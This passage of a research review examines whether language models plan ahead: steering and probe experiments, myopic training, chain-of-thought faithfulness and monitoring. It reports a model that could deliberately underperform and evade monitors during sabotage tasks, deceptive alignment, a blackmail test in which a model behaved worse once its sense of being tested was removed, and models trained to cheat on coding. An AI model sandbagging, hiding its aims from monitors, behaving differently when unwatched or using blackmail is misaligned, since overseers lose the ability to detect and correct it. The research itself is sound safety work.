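Strong steering also left many responses without a readable answer, so the researchers ended most of their tests before reaching a strength of 20. They reported a flip rate if at least 20 responses were readable. Some of these rates may be very imprecise, since ten flips out of 20 gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 70%.

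### A stored answer or a changed judgement?

Cox and colleagues reject two alternative explanations of the flipped answers. The first is that strong steering simply damages the model's reasoning. The control is evidence against this, as are steered responses that argue coherently from a false premise to the new answer. The second is that steering changes the written reasoning, which then determines the answer. They argue that the text can't have produced the answer in some steered responses, because the reasoning is correct and the answer doesn't follow from it.

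This reply does not show that the model had stored an answer, because Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens in which the model states its answer. Steering those tokens could change the answer regardless of the reasoning. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering just before the final-answer phrase.

The probe read the hidden state at the final colon of the prompt, but the steering began only after it. If the model had stored an answer at the colon, the experiment left that answer in place. The flips show that this direction can affect the answer while the model writes, but not that the model normally uses what the probe found. Steering only at the colon would be a more direct test of that.

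Two results also suggest that predicting an answer and controlling it are different things:

- On logical deduction, the probes predicted answers fairly poorly, but steering along their directions still beat the control.
- In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe predicted answers about anachronisms with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering changed hardly any more answers than the control did.

Reasoning models may rely less on any early answer, as Cox and colleagues suggest, or this way of steering may not work well on GPT-OSS-20B.

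Steering most plausibly flips answers by changing how the model judges the sentence, perhaps while also pushing it directly towards certain answer words. For example, steering may make an absurd claim about sport seem plausible to the model. This explanation fits the words that Cox and colleagues linked to the directions, such as "impossible" and "unacceptable", and it doesn't require the model to have stored "yes" or "no".

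Researchers could test this explanation by adding the existing sports vector for "yes" while a model answers questions about anachronisms. In the sports task, "yes" means that a sentence is plausible, while in the anachronism task it means that something in the sentence is out of place. The model should therefore say "yes" more often if the vector represents the answer word, and "no" more often if it represents plausibility.

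The experiment doesn't clearly meet either part of Hanna and Ameisen's definition. The steering acts on the answer itself as well as on earlier tokens, so its effect need not come from a representation of a later answer. The reasoning sometimes fits the new answer, but the steering also acts directly on every token of that reasoning. If it changes how the model judges each sentence, the model could write a fitting argument without working backwards from a conclusion.

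### Correctness that steering cannot produce

A direction may predict something very well and still be useless for steering. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in a very small model, with 3 million parameters, trained from scratch on arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to reach a target by combining some of six numbers. For the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, one solution is 10 × 50 − 75. The model writes out each move, and a special marker when it abandons an attempt and returns to an earlier position.

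The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether the target was still reachable from the current numbers and whether the final expression would be correct. The correctness probes were better than chance early in the response, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end.

They then looked for a direction that would make the model solve more puzzles. They tried the probes' weights, difference-in-means vectors, and vectors trained directly to make a correct final answer more likely. They also varied the layer, the part of the layer, the position and the strength.

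None of these directions consistently helped. In tests that steered the model's attention heads on 256 new puzzles, the best settings corrected five wrong answers but made three or four correct ones wrong. If each change were equally likely to correct an answer or make it wrong, at least five of eight changes would be corrections 36% of the time. Steering at more points changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

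The vectors did affect the model's behaviour, including the length of its responses and how often it backtracked. They may have failed to improve its answers because a signal that an attempt is going well doesn't specify the next move. Cox and colleagues' questions have only two possible answers, so one vector can push every answer towards "yes", but the correct move differs between puzzles, so no single vector can supply it for all of them. A vector that represents "this will work" might even make the model less likely to abandon a failing attempt.

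In the puzzle above, the model can still reach the target of 425 after multiplying 6 by 75, since 450 − 3 × 10 + 50 ÷ 10 = 425. The paper incorrectly says that the model would have to go back. If the reachability labels contain similar mistakes, the results based on them are less reliable. The labels for final answers should not be affected, since anyone can check them by evaluating the expression.

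These directions fail the first part of Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because adding them doesn't reliably cause the outcome they predict. The model may still use its correctness signal, for instance to decide when to backtrack. The result comes from one tiny model and one kind of puzzle, so it shows that a probe can be accurate even when steering along its direction doesn't work reliably, but not how often this happens in larger models.

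### Swapping layers to change the topic

Pochinkov and colleagues changed the topic of a paragraph by combining stored hidden states from two prompts:

1. Both prompts asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about a second topic. In prompt A, this was polycystic kidney disease, and in prompt B it was monster trucks.
2. The researchers stored the hidden state at the break between the two paragraphs, in every layer, for each prompt.
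3. They built hybrids from the two sets. Each hybrid used the states from one prompt up to layer $K$ and the states from the other prompt in all later layers:

$$\left(h^A_1, \ldots, h^A_K,\; h^B_{K+1}, \ldots, h^B_N\right)$$

4. They transplanted each hybrid into a blank prompt, as in their other experiments, and measured how similar the continuations were to the original paragraphs on each topic.
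5. They repeated this for different values of $K$ and in both directions, to see which layers changed the topic.

Swapping the first 25 layers changed the similarity by less than 0.05. Layers 25 to 35 had the largest effect, between 0.15 and 0.25. The final layer added about 0.1, which the researchers attribute to its direct influence on the first word.

The paper is unclear about which model was used in this test. Its main model is Llama-3.2-3B, which it lists as having 28 layers, but it reports this test for a model with 42. In an earlier write-up, Pochinkov and colleagues state that they used Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. Layers 25 to 35 are at about 60% to 83% of Gemma-2-9B's depth, which matches the paper's summary of 60% to 80%. The result doesn't show where Llama-3.2-3B represents its next topic.

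The test also doesn't show where Gemma determines the topic. The blank prompt contains no topic, so the model can get it only from the first word or by attending to the inserted states. The test therefore shows which layers' stored states later tokens rely on. The model may have retrieved the topic in an earlier layer and kept it in the residual stream. In their 2024 study of Gemma-2-9B, Pochinkov and colleagues found that attention outputs in the first 18 layers, where swapping states had little effect, already distinguished one paragraph from another.

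The scoring makes even the 60% to 80% range uncertain. Pochinkov and colleagues generated 64 continuations of each hybrid and kept the best match for each topic. If each continuation had only a 5% chance of being about monster trucks, there would still be a 96% chance that at least one of the 64 was. A high score therefore shows that a hybrid can produce the topic, but not that it usually does. They also used only one pair of topics, so the pattern may not hold for others.

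The layer swap partly meets the first part of the definition, because the hidden states at the break can determine the topic of a whole paragraph. But it shows this only in a blank prompt. In the original text, the model can get the topic from the instructions, so it may not need the states at the break. To find out, researchers would have to insert the monster-truck states into the kidney-disease prompt and see which topic the model writes about.

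The test provides no evidence on the second part. The new paragraph starts right after the inserted state, and the first paragraph isn't in the prompt, so there is no earlier text for the model to adapt. Researchers could instead ask for a paragraph that names its topic only in the last sentence, then check whether changing the states at the paragraph break also changes the clues in the earlier sentences.

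### Steering the format

The main work on steering the format of a response is *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024), which computes vectors from the difference between a model's activations on prompts with and without an instruction. Adding such a vector to the activations made models follow rules about format, length, and which words to include or avoid, even when the prompt didn't state the rule. It also helped when the prompt did state it. Models could follow several rules at once. Vectors from an instruction-tuned model also helped the base model follow instructions, sometimes more than the base model's own vectors did.

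Adding these vectors to a model's activations can have a similar effect to adding an instruction. This doesn't show that a model represents a format it has chosen for itself, because the researchers derived the vectors from explicit instructions. Similarly, a vector for "answer briefly" could shorten a response even if the model never estimates how long its normal responses will be.

No newer study seems to have steered the larger structure of a response, such as the order of its sections, or tested whether a model prepares for a format before using it. The format often starts with the first token, so the response has no earlier text in which the model could prepare. The rules about including a word are better suited to testing Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, since researchers could check whether the text before the required word leads up to it naturally or the model just inserts it.

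A better test of format would use prompts that let the model choose the format. Researchers could average the pre-generation states that lead to a table, subtract the average of those that lead to ordinary paragraphs, and add the resulting vector only at the end of new prompts. If the model then opened with a sentence such as "The table below compares the three phones" and went on to write the table, the vector would have changed both the format and the text that introduces it.

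## What the findings say about next-token training and myopia

Researchers call language models "myopic" in two senses that are easy to confuse. The first is about how far ahead the information in a model's hidden states reaches. Probes measure this distance, and Xu and colleagues found that it is usually short. The second is about the training objective, which is myopic if it does not reward a computation for helping to predict later tokens.

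Neither kind of myopia implies the other. A model may have a short horizon because it can write down its intermediate results, even if its training rewarded preparation. A model with a myopic objective may look far ahead when that helps it predict the next token. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 forum post, gives the example of chess, where predicting a good player's next move probably requires considering the replies to it.

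### Why ordinary training rewards preparation

Next-token training sounds myopic in the second sense, because each prediction concerns only one token. But training minimises the sum of the losses over all positions in a text. Wu and colleagues imagine that the model uses a separate copy of its weights, $\theta_i$, at each position $i$, and write the total loss as

$$\ell(\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_i)$$

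The loss at position $i$ depends on the earlier copies because attention reads the hidden states that they produced. In a real model, all the copies are the same weights $\theta$, so the gradient that training follows is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{i}\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The first sum improves each position's own prediction, and the second changes the computation at position $i$ to reduce the loss at a later position $j$. Suppose a text mentions the Eiffel Tower and names its city 20 words later. The second sum rewards the model for retrieving "Paris" at the word "Tower", even if the next word is "is". Ordinary training is therefore not myopic in the second sense.

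The equation doesn't show how much this reward for preparation matters. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient during the training of Pythia-410M, a small open-weight model, and found that the first part was consistently larger.

### Training without credit for later tokens

Wu and colleagues' two explanations for forward-looking information differ in which part of the gradient produces it. In pre-caching, the model computes something now only because it will help later, so the second sum is needed. In the breadcrumbs explanation, whatever helps with the current prediction also happens to help later, so the first sum is enough.

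To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained models with the second sum removed. These myopic models can still read earlier hidden states, but a later loss can't change how the model computes those states. The "myopia gap" is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. If this gap is small, breadcrumbs are enough for a model to do well.

They first built a task that requires preparation. At each position, a two-layer model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The correct output is

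$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The easy method is to compute the sine of each number when it arrives and add up ten stored sines when the switch is on. The sine of the current number doesn't help with the current output, but a model that doesn't store it has to compute all ten sines in its last layer. The table shows the error divided by $p$, which is 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

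| Probability that the sum is needed | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Error with myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models barely learned the task. Linear probes found the sine of the current number in the ordinary models' first layer, as pre-caching predicts. At $p = 0.01$, about 90% of these sines are never used (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but the model still computes them.

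Preparation also helped with multiplication. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. In another test, adding unnecessary zeros to the inputs improved the ordinary model's results, presumably because it used the extra positions for calculation, but reduced the myopic model's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 39% to 5%.

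### A small gap for ordinary text

The gap was much smaller for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of up to 64 tokens. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct token.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading an ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
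| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, or 94% as much. Breadcrumbs therefore account for most of the benefit of context in this model. Preparing for later tokens only slightly worsens next-token prediction. In the third row, a model that relies on another model for all preparation, and so can use its own computation for the next token, has a loss only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

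These sequences are too short to reveal much about whole responses. Information about a 400-token answer could be of little use in a 64-token text, so the experiment might miss the kind of preparation that length probes would detect.

Wu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between the two grew with model size, and they conclude that pre-caching is more important in larger models. However, the models had already had ordinary training before the comparison. The larger ones may have had more pre-caching to unlearn and were trained with lower learning rates, so part of the growing gap could reflect slower adjustment.

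### Later tests and a third explanation

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, that predate Wu and colleagues' paper. The experiments compared four ordinary models with four myopic ones, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopia again reduced performance only slightly in the smallest model and more in the larger ones. The post gives no figures and warns against treating the result as strong evidence.

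In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap. Their tiny models, trained on 64-token extracts from children's stories, had a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training.

The difference from Wu and colleagues' 0.12 may come partly from where each team blocked the gradient. Attention uses "key" and "value" weights to convert earlier hidden states into a form that later positions can search and read. Wu and colleagues blocked the gradient before this conversion, so a myopic model could still learn how to read earlier states. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after the conversion. If their code does this, these weights can learn only from a token's attention to itself, and the gap also includes the effect of reading earlier states badly.

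Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at token 50 will also run at token 10, where it may be useless. They demonstrated this with a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its hidden states contained information even about squares that didn't affect the next legal moves. The researchers tracked each part of the gradient during training and found that both pre-caching and circuit sharing contributed to this information, while the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero.

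In the story models, probes for grammatical features worked about equally well after either kind of training. The exception was a token's position in the full story, which the models had to infer from a short extract. Pre-caching started to contribute to this feature partway through training. This position feature is the closest thing Rofin and colleagues measured to progress through a response, so the result is a hint that preparation could matter for length.

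Their test on Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained Google model, pointed the other way. For each of many internal features, they removed the feature at position $i$ and measured the change $d_j$ in the model's prediction of each later token $j$. They then calculated

$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A high value means the feature mainly affects later predictions, which suggests pre-caching. Features with high values contributed less than features with low values to linear predictions of upcoming tokens. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about linear predictions of the next few tokens, but the test looked only about five tokens ahead. It also measures what features do in a finished model, not why training produced them.

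In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested whether storing information for later competes with predicting the next token. They gave a model a separate step for each job at every token. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a 53-million-parameter model and by 0.068 in a 1.7-billion-parameter one. They suggest that the benefit would keep growing with model size.

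But the growth seems to come from the extra computation. Compared with their control model, which had the extra step without the separation, separation improved the loss by 0.019 to 0.021 at all five sizes. Preparing for later tokens therefore appears to interfere only slightly with predicting the next one, as Wu and colleagues' result of 0.02 also suggests.

### What reinforcement learning adds

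Next-token training rewards useful hidden states, but it doesn't reward choosing a token for its consequences. The training text already exists, so the model's prediction at one position can't change what comes next. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this "consequence-blindness". Predicting an unlikely word because it would make the rest of the text easier to predict doesn't lower the training loss.

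Reinforcement learning on whole responses removes this limit. The model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the response receives a reward $R(y)$, for instance 1 if the final answer is correct. In the simplest version, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token. The reward for the complete response multiplies every term, so even the first token gets credit for a correct ending.

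For example, suppose 70% of the solutions in the training text start with a shortcut that works 40% of the time, and 30% start with a slower method that works 90% of the time. Next-token training teaches the model to start with the shortcut 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning pushes it towards the slower method because that method succeeds more often.

This creates an incentive to plan, but it doesn't show that the model plans. The model could learn which openings tend to succeed without representing the rest of the solution. Xu and colleagues' task-trained model had learned from whole responses, yet the probe couldn't decode its answer to a counting problem even one digit before the end. Dong and colleagues predicted length better in tuned models than in base ones, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the other differences between the models.

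### Myopia as a safety property

Alignment researchers became interested in myopia because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Such a model gives up something now for a benefit later. An agent that cares only about its immediate reward should have no reason to do this.

The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the idea with a button that gives an agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent should press the button, while an agent that refuses gives up reward now for more later, as a deceptive model would.

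The main objection is that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic reasoning, because different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Even an agent that cares only about the present might refuse to press the button. If it expects the agents in other episodes to reason as it does, it may conclude that either they all press and each gets a total of −9, or none press and each gets 0. The essay concludes that researchers don't yet have a precise definition of the myopic reasoning they want.

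Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, because all their computation would go toward predicting the next token. However, removing the gradients between positions would not make reinforcement learning myopic, because the reward for the whole response would reinforce each token. The model could still learn to choose tokens for their later effects.

A more recent proposal changes the reward instead. In an interview by Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), which trains a model to choose actions that a human judges to be good, without rewarding it for what those actions lead to. This is meant to prevent the model from learning multi-step ways of exploiting a flawed reward. The human can still think ahead when judging an action, so the whole system doesn't have to be short-sighted.

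### What breadcrumbs could explain

Breadcrumbs could explain much of the evidence that hidden states predict response length. The type of request and its apparent difficulty affect both the opening words and the length. Lin and colleagues linked the opening "Alright" to long responses and "First" to short ones, so information that helps a model choose between such openings would also help a probe predict length.

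The same applies to the subject of the next paragraph, which affects almost every word, and to some early answers. In the soldier and iPhone example, the clash that reveals the anachronism also helps the model predict the rest of the sentence.

Breadcrumbs can even produce a response plan, because the term describes why a model learned a representation, not whether the model uses it. Representing "accountant" in order to write "an" is planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but it helps predict the next word, so a model can learn to do it without any training signal from later tokens.

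Rhymes are harder to explain with breadcrumbs. Replacing Gemma-3-27B's hidden state at a line break often changed the rhyme at the end of the next line, but knowing the rhyme probably does little to help predict that line's first word, so pre-caching is a more natural explanation. DeepSeek-R1's early answers to recall questions are also hard to explain with breadcrumbs, because the model's next words may be the same whichever option it will choose. But circuit sharing could explain these answers without any preparation, because in many training texts the answer comes directly after the question.

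It could also explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters from the start of a line, when the count matters mainly near the end.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested them on whole responses. Researchers could train an ordinary model and a myopic one on long texts and fit the same length probe to both. If the probe worked equally well on both, models would not need pre-caching to represent length. If it worked much better on the ordinary model, even after accounting for differences in the text the two models write, breadcrumbs alone would not explain how the ordinary model represents length.

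## What the findings say about trusting written reasoning

If a model has already settled on "yes" by the end of the prompt, whatever the reason, the steps it then writes may justify that answer without having produced it. Cox and colleagues call this post-hoc reasoning. It matters because people read chains of thought to find out why a model acted as it did, and AI companies run programs called monitors that search the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Both uses rely on the reasoning being faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

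### When the model needs the written steps

The opposing argument starts from a limit on how much a model can compute before it writes a token. A model with $L$ layers can carry out roughly $L$ sequential operations for each token. Once it has written an intermediate result, the computation for the next token can start from that result at the first layer, so $n$ tokens allow up to about $nL$ sequential operations. If a task needs more than $L$ sequential operations and the model still solves it reliably, the model must be using at least some of the written steps to compute the answer. Qwen3-32B's parity results fit this argument, since it did no better than chance without its written count.

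In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), researchers suppressed internal representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses for unwritten reasoning. On GSM8K, this did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that writing the steps down reduces how much the model has to hold internally.

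But models can also do several steps without writing them down. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues found representations of the intermediate results, 21 and 42, and then the answer, 49, at successively later layers. A written solution to this sum could be accurate but unnecessary for reaching the answer. More capable models may need fewer written steps.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures in cases where the model demonstrably needed its written reasoning to reach the answer, so post-hoc justification can't explain them. One possible explanation is that a model writes down the calculations it needs but leaves out why it chose its approach.

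### What models write after steering flips their answer

Cox and colleagues examined the reasoning that models wrote when steering had pushed them from a correct answer to a wrong one. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, judged whether each response contained a false statement and whether the answer followed from the reasoning. The table shows its judgements of 200 randomly chosen responses.

| | Answer follows | Answer does not follow |
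|---|---|---|
| All statements true | 2.5% | 20% |
| At least one false statement | 23.5% | 54% |

In a question about a fruit stand, Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. In a question about a golf tournament, steering pushed Qwen2.5-1.5B towards agreeing that Ada finished first. In the prompt, Mel finished above Ada, but the model wrote that this meant Ada finished above Mel, which supported the wrong answer.

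These rates are weaker evidence of post-hoc reasoning than they may seem. True statements and valid logic can't lead to a wrong answer, so every one of these responses must contain a false statement or a bad inference. (The 2.5% in the top left cell are presumably mistakes by GPT-5-mini.) Ordinary errors have the same faults, and Cox and colleagues classified only steered responses. If the same models' unsteered errors contained far fewer false statements that support the answer, that would be better evidence that the steered models were producing reasoning to fit a fixed conclusion.

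More than half of the responses had both faults, which suggests that steering often damaged the reasoning instead of redirecting it. This became more common as the steering got stronger, and the sample combines all strengths. The labels are somewhat unreliable. When GPT-5-mini judged the same 200 responses again, 81.5% got the same label, and the share with both faults rose to 61%.

The 23.5% are the most troublesome for readers, because a coherent argument from a false statement looks convincing to anyone who doesn't know the facts. The answer about limes is easier to catch because it contradicts the text before it. The experiment shows that small instruction-tuned models can write such convincing arguments, but it didn't measure how often they do so without steering. It is also weak evidence about reasoning models, because the same steering barely affected GPT-OSS-20B.

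### Why an early answer does not make reasoning unfaithful

An answer that a probe can decode early may be only a first guess. Suppose a model's early guess matches its final answer on 90% of questions. The reasoning may have changed the answer on the other 10%, and nobody could have known beforehand which ones. Even when the answer stays the same, the reasoning may have been a real check that would have changed it if the model had found an error. Cox and colleagues describe the early answers as "held defeasibly", because contrary reasoning often overrides them.

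An explanation can also be accurate even when it comes after the decision. If a model detects an anachronism, such as the soldier's iPhone, and then writes that iPhones did not exist during the Second World War, it gives the real reason for its answer, even though writing it down didn't produce the answer.

Post-hoc reasoning can be desirable. If a model knows the answer to an easy question but makes a mistake in its written steps, a user would probably prefer it to ignore the mistake and give the right answer. Cox and colleagues point out that this reasoning would be unfaithful, and that training a model to be helpful may encourage such behavior.

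An explanation fails more seriously when it leaves out a cause. Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted hints into questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Cox and colleagues report that the models did so in fewer than 20% of cases. A probe that decodes the answer early wouldn't reveal this omission, because it shows which answer the model is likely to give but not why.

### How to test a particular answer

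Researchers need one test for whether the written reasoning affected the answer and another for whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

For the effect of the reasoning, researchers could vary the early state and the text independently. Let $P(s, r)$ be the probability that the model finally answers "yes" when its early state favours answer $s$ and the written reasoning supports answer $r$. The effects of the text and of the early state are then

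$$E_{\text{text}} = P(\text{yes}, \text{yes}) - P(\text{yes}, \text{no})$$

$$E_{\text{state}} = P(\text{yes}, \text{yes}) - P(\text{no}, \text{yes})$$

If the text has a large effect on the answer and the early state has almost none, the model relied on what it wrote. If only the early state matters, the reasoning was a justification for an answer the model already had. If both effects are close to zero, the model may be working out the answer again from the question at the end.

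Cox and colleagues approximated the effect of the text by replacing correct reasoning with a misleading version. On questions about social norms, the models changed 10% to 38% of their answers, a much smaller share than on questions about anachronisms. The researchers did not measure the effect of the early state with the text held fixed, because they steered the model only while it was writing.

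Researchers could test whether a model's stated reasons are accurate by editing the question. If the explanation gives the iPhone as the reason, replacing it with a field telephone should change the answer. They could then change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the order of the options or a hint about the expected answer. If that changes the answer, the explanation has left out a cause. This test needs no access to hidden states, so outsiders could use it on commercial models.

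### Steps that barely affect the answer

Written reasoning may also mix steps that the model uses with steps that it ignores. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of each step separately. They slightly changed the numbers in a step $s$ to make an altered step $s'$, then made the model answer immediately after it. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score is

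$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|p_1(s) - p_1(s')\big| + \big|p_0(s) - p_0(s')\big|\Big)$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the model's original final answer with the earlier steps intact, and $p_0$ is the same probability with them altered. The second condition matters because a step can seem useless only because the earlier steps already contain the same information.

The researchers call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005, which means altering it moves the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of steps fell below this threshold in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative and useful steps were mixed in the same response.

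The score probably exaggerates how much of the reasoning is decorative, because it measures a step's effect on an answer given immediately after it. Suppose a model solving a Parity problem has counted 20 of 40 digits. If it had to answer then, it would be about 50% confident in its answer whether its count was 6 or 7, so the step scores close to zero. But if the count is off by one and the model continues from it, the final answer will be wrong. This bias would also help explain why later steps score higher on average and why most low-scoring steps are intermediate calculations.

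Deleting steps from a model's written reasoning partly tests whether the model needs them. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps and had it answer from the rest. This shows that the model can answer without reading the deleted steps. It may still have needed to write them, because the remaining steps may contain results it worked out there.

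Retraining avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened solutions, and its average reasoning on new MATH problems fell from 732 to 488 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 88%. That is a reduction of one third, not 66% as the paper states, because 488 is two thirds of 732. The unchanged accuracy is fairly good evidence that the model hadn't needed about a third of its text.

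### Does "Wait" lead to real work?

A step in which the model appears to check its work may have no influence on the answer, even though it makes the response look careful. Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers that came before a correct check and left the check unchanged. Sometimes the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, and sometimes it ignored the check and answered wrongly.

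Merzouk and colleagues suggest using a length probe to detect such cases. They argue that if a model writes "Wait" and the probe's estimate of the remaining length doesn't rise, the model may not actually be reconsidering. In their test the estimate usually rose, but the probe may have been reacting to the word itself.

However, even a perfectly accurate length probe can't distinguish reasoning that affects the answer from reasoning that doesn't. Suppose that after "Wait", a model writes a 70-token check and then ignores it. The estimate should rise because the remaining length has increased, but Zhao and colleagues' score for the check would be close to zero. A model may also correct a multiplication error in ten tokens, which would change the answer but barely raise the estimate. At most, an estimate that stays low suggests that the model isn't about to reconsider at length.

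Researchers could combine the two methods by recording, at each "Wait", the change in the length estimate, the number of tokens the model goes on to write, and how much altering those tokens changes the final answer. If the length estimate predicted the effect on the answer better than the number of tokens did, it would contain some information about reasoning that affects the answer. The experiment would need reasoning models or harder problems, because "Wait" never appeared in Llama-3.1-8B's 1,313 test responses to GSM8K problems and appeared only three times in Qwen3-32B's.

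### Monitoring in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and warned in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, describes monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about misbehaviour. Monitorability differs from faithfulness, because a justification written after a decision can still reveal a bad motive, and a faithful calculation may reveal nothing about motives.

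Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and includes incriminating information less often. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows an ability more than a tendency. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This inference relies on the argument from necessity, which is plausible for tasks that require many written steps, but a model could still write the steps it needs without mentioning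 its aim. OpenAI concludes that alignment auditing needs techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

The design of future models could weaken the argument further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped model, which runs layers several times before it writes a token. If a 64-layer model ran all its layers four times, it could do about 256 sequential operations per token instead of 64, so fewer tasks would require written reasoning. The safety experts in the article were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

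### What internal probes could add

Hidden states could reveal some of what the written reasoning leaves out. For this purpose, Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, which ranks words by how strongly a hidden state disposes the model to write them, now or later. For each layer $l$, they calculated the average effect of a small change in the hidden state on the final layer at the same and later positions:

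$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average covers a thousand texts, so the lens identifies words that the hidden state makes more likely in general, not just in one context. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_l$ and then applying the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The lens can detect content before the model writes it. At the start of the line after "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight", and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the representation of "fight" with that of "light", the model wrote "morning light". The replacement changed both the rhyming word and the word before it, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires, but this is only one example.

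The lens also worked on unwritten steps of reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider without naming it. Swapping the representation of "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5.

In a safety test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", that share fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180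 runs. The written remarks about a test therefore seem to have reflected something that influenced the model's behaviour.

But the lens can miss information that a model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke them in roughly the right place, but the lens showed no character count. The count appeared only when the prompt included a question about it. A model might also carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without the lens showing it, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens reveals all misaligned reasoning. The standard version also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

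The lens can also show information that the model isn't using for the task. While the model continued a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish", but replacing that representation with "French" didn't change the language of the continuation. A word such as "fraud" might mean that the model is planning a fraud, has noticed one, or is reading about one. Other researchers had trained a model to cheat on coding tasks, first with documents about cheating and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for cheating. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" already appeared after the first stage.

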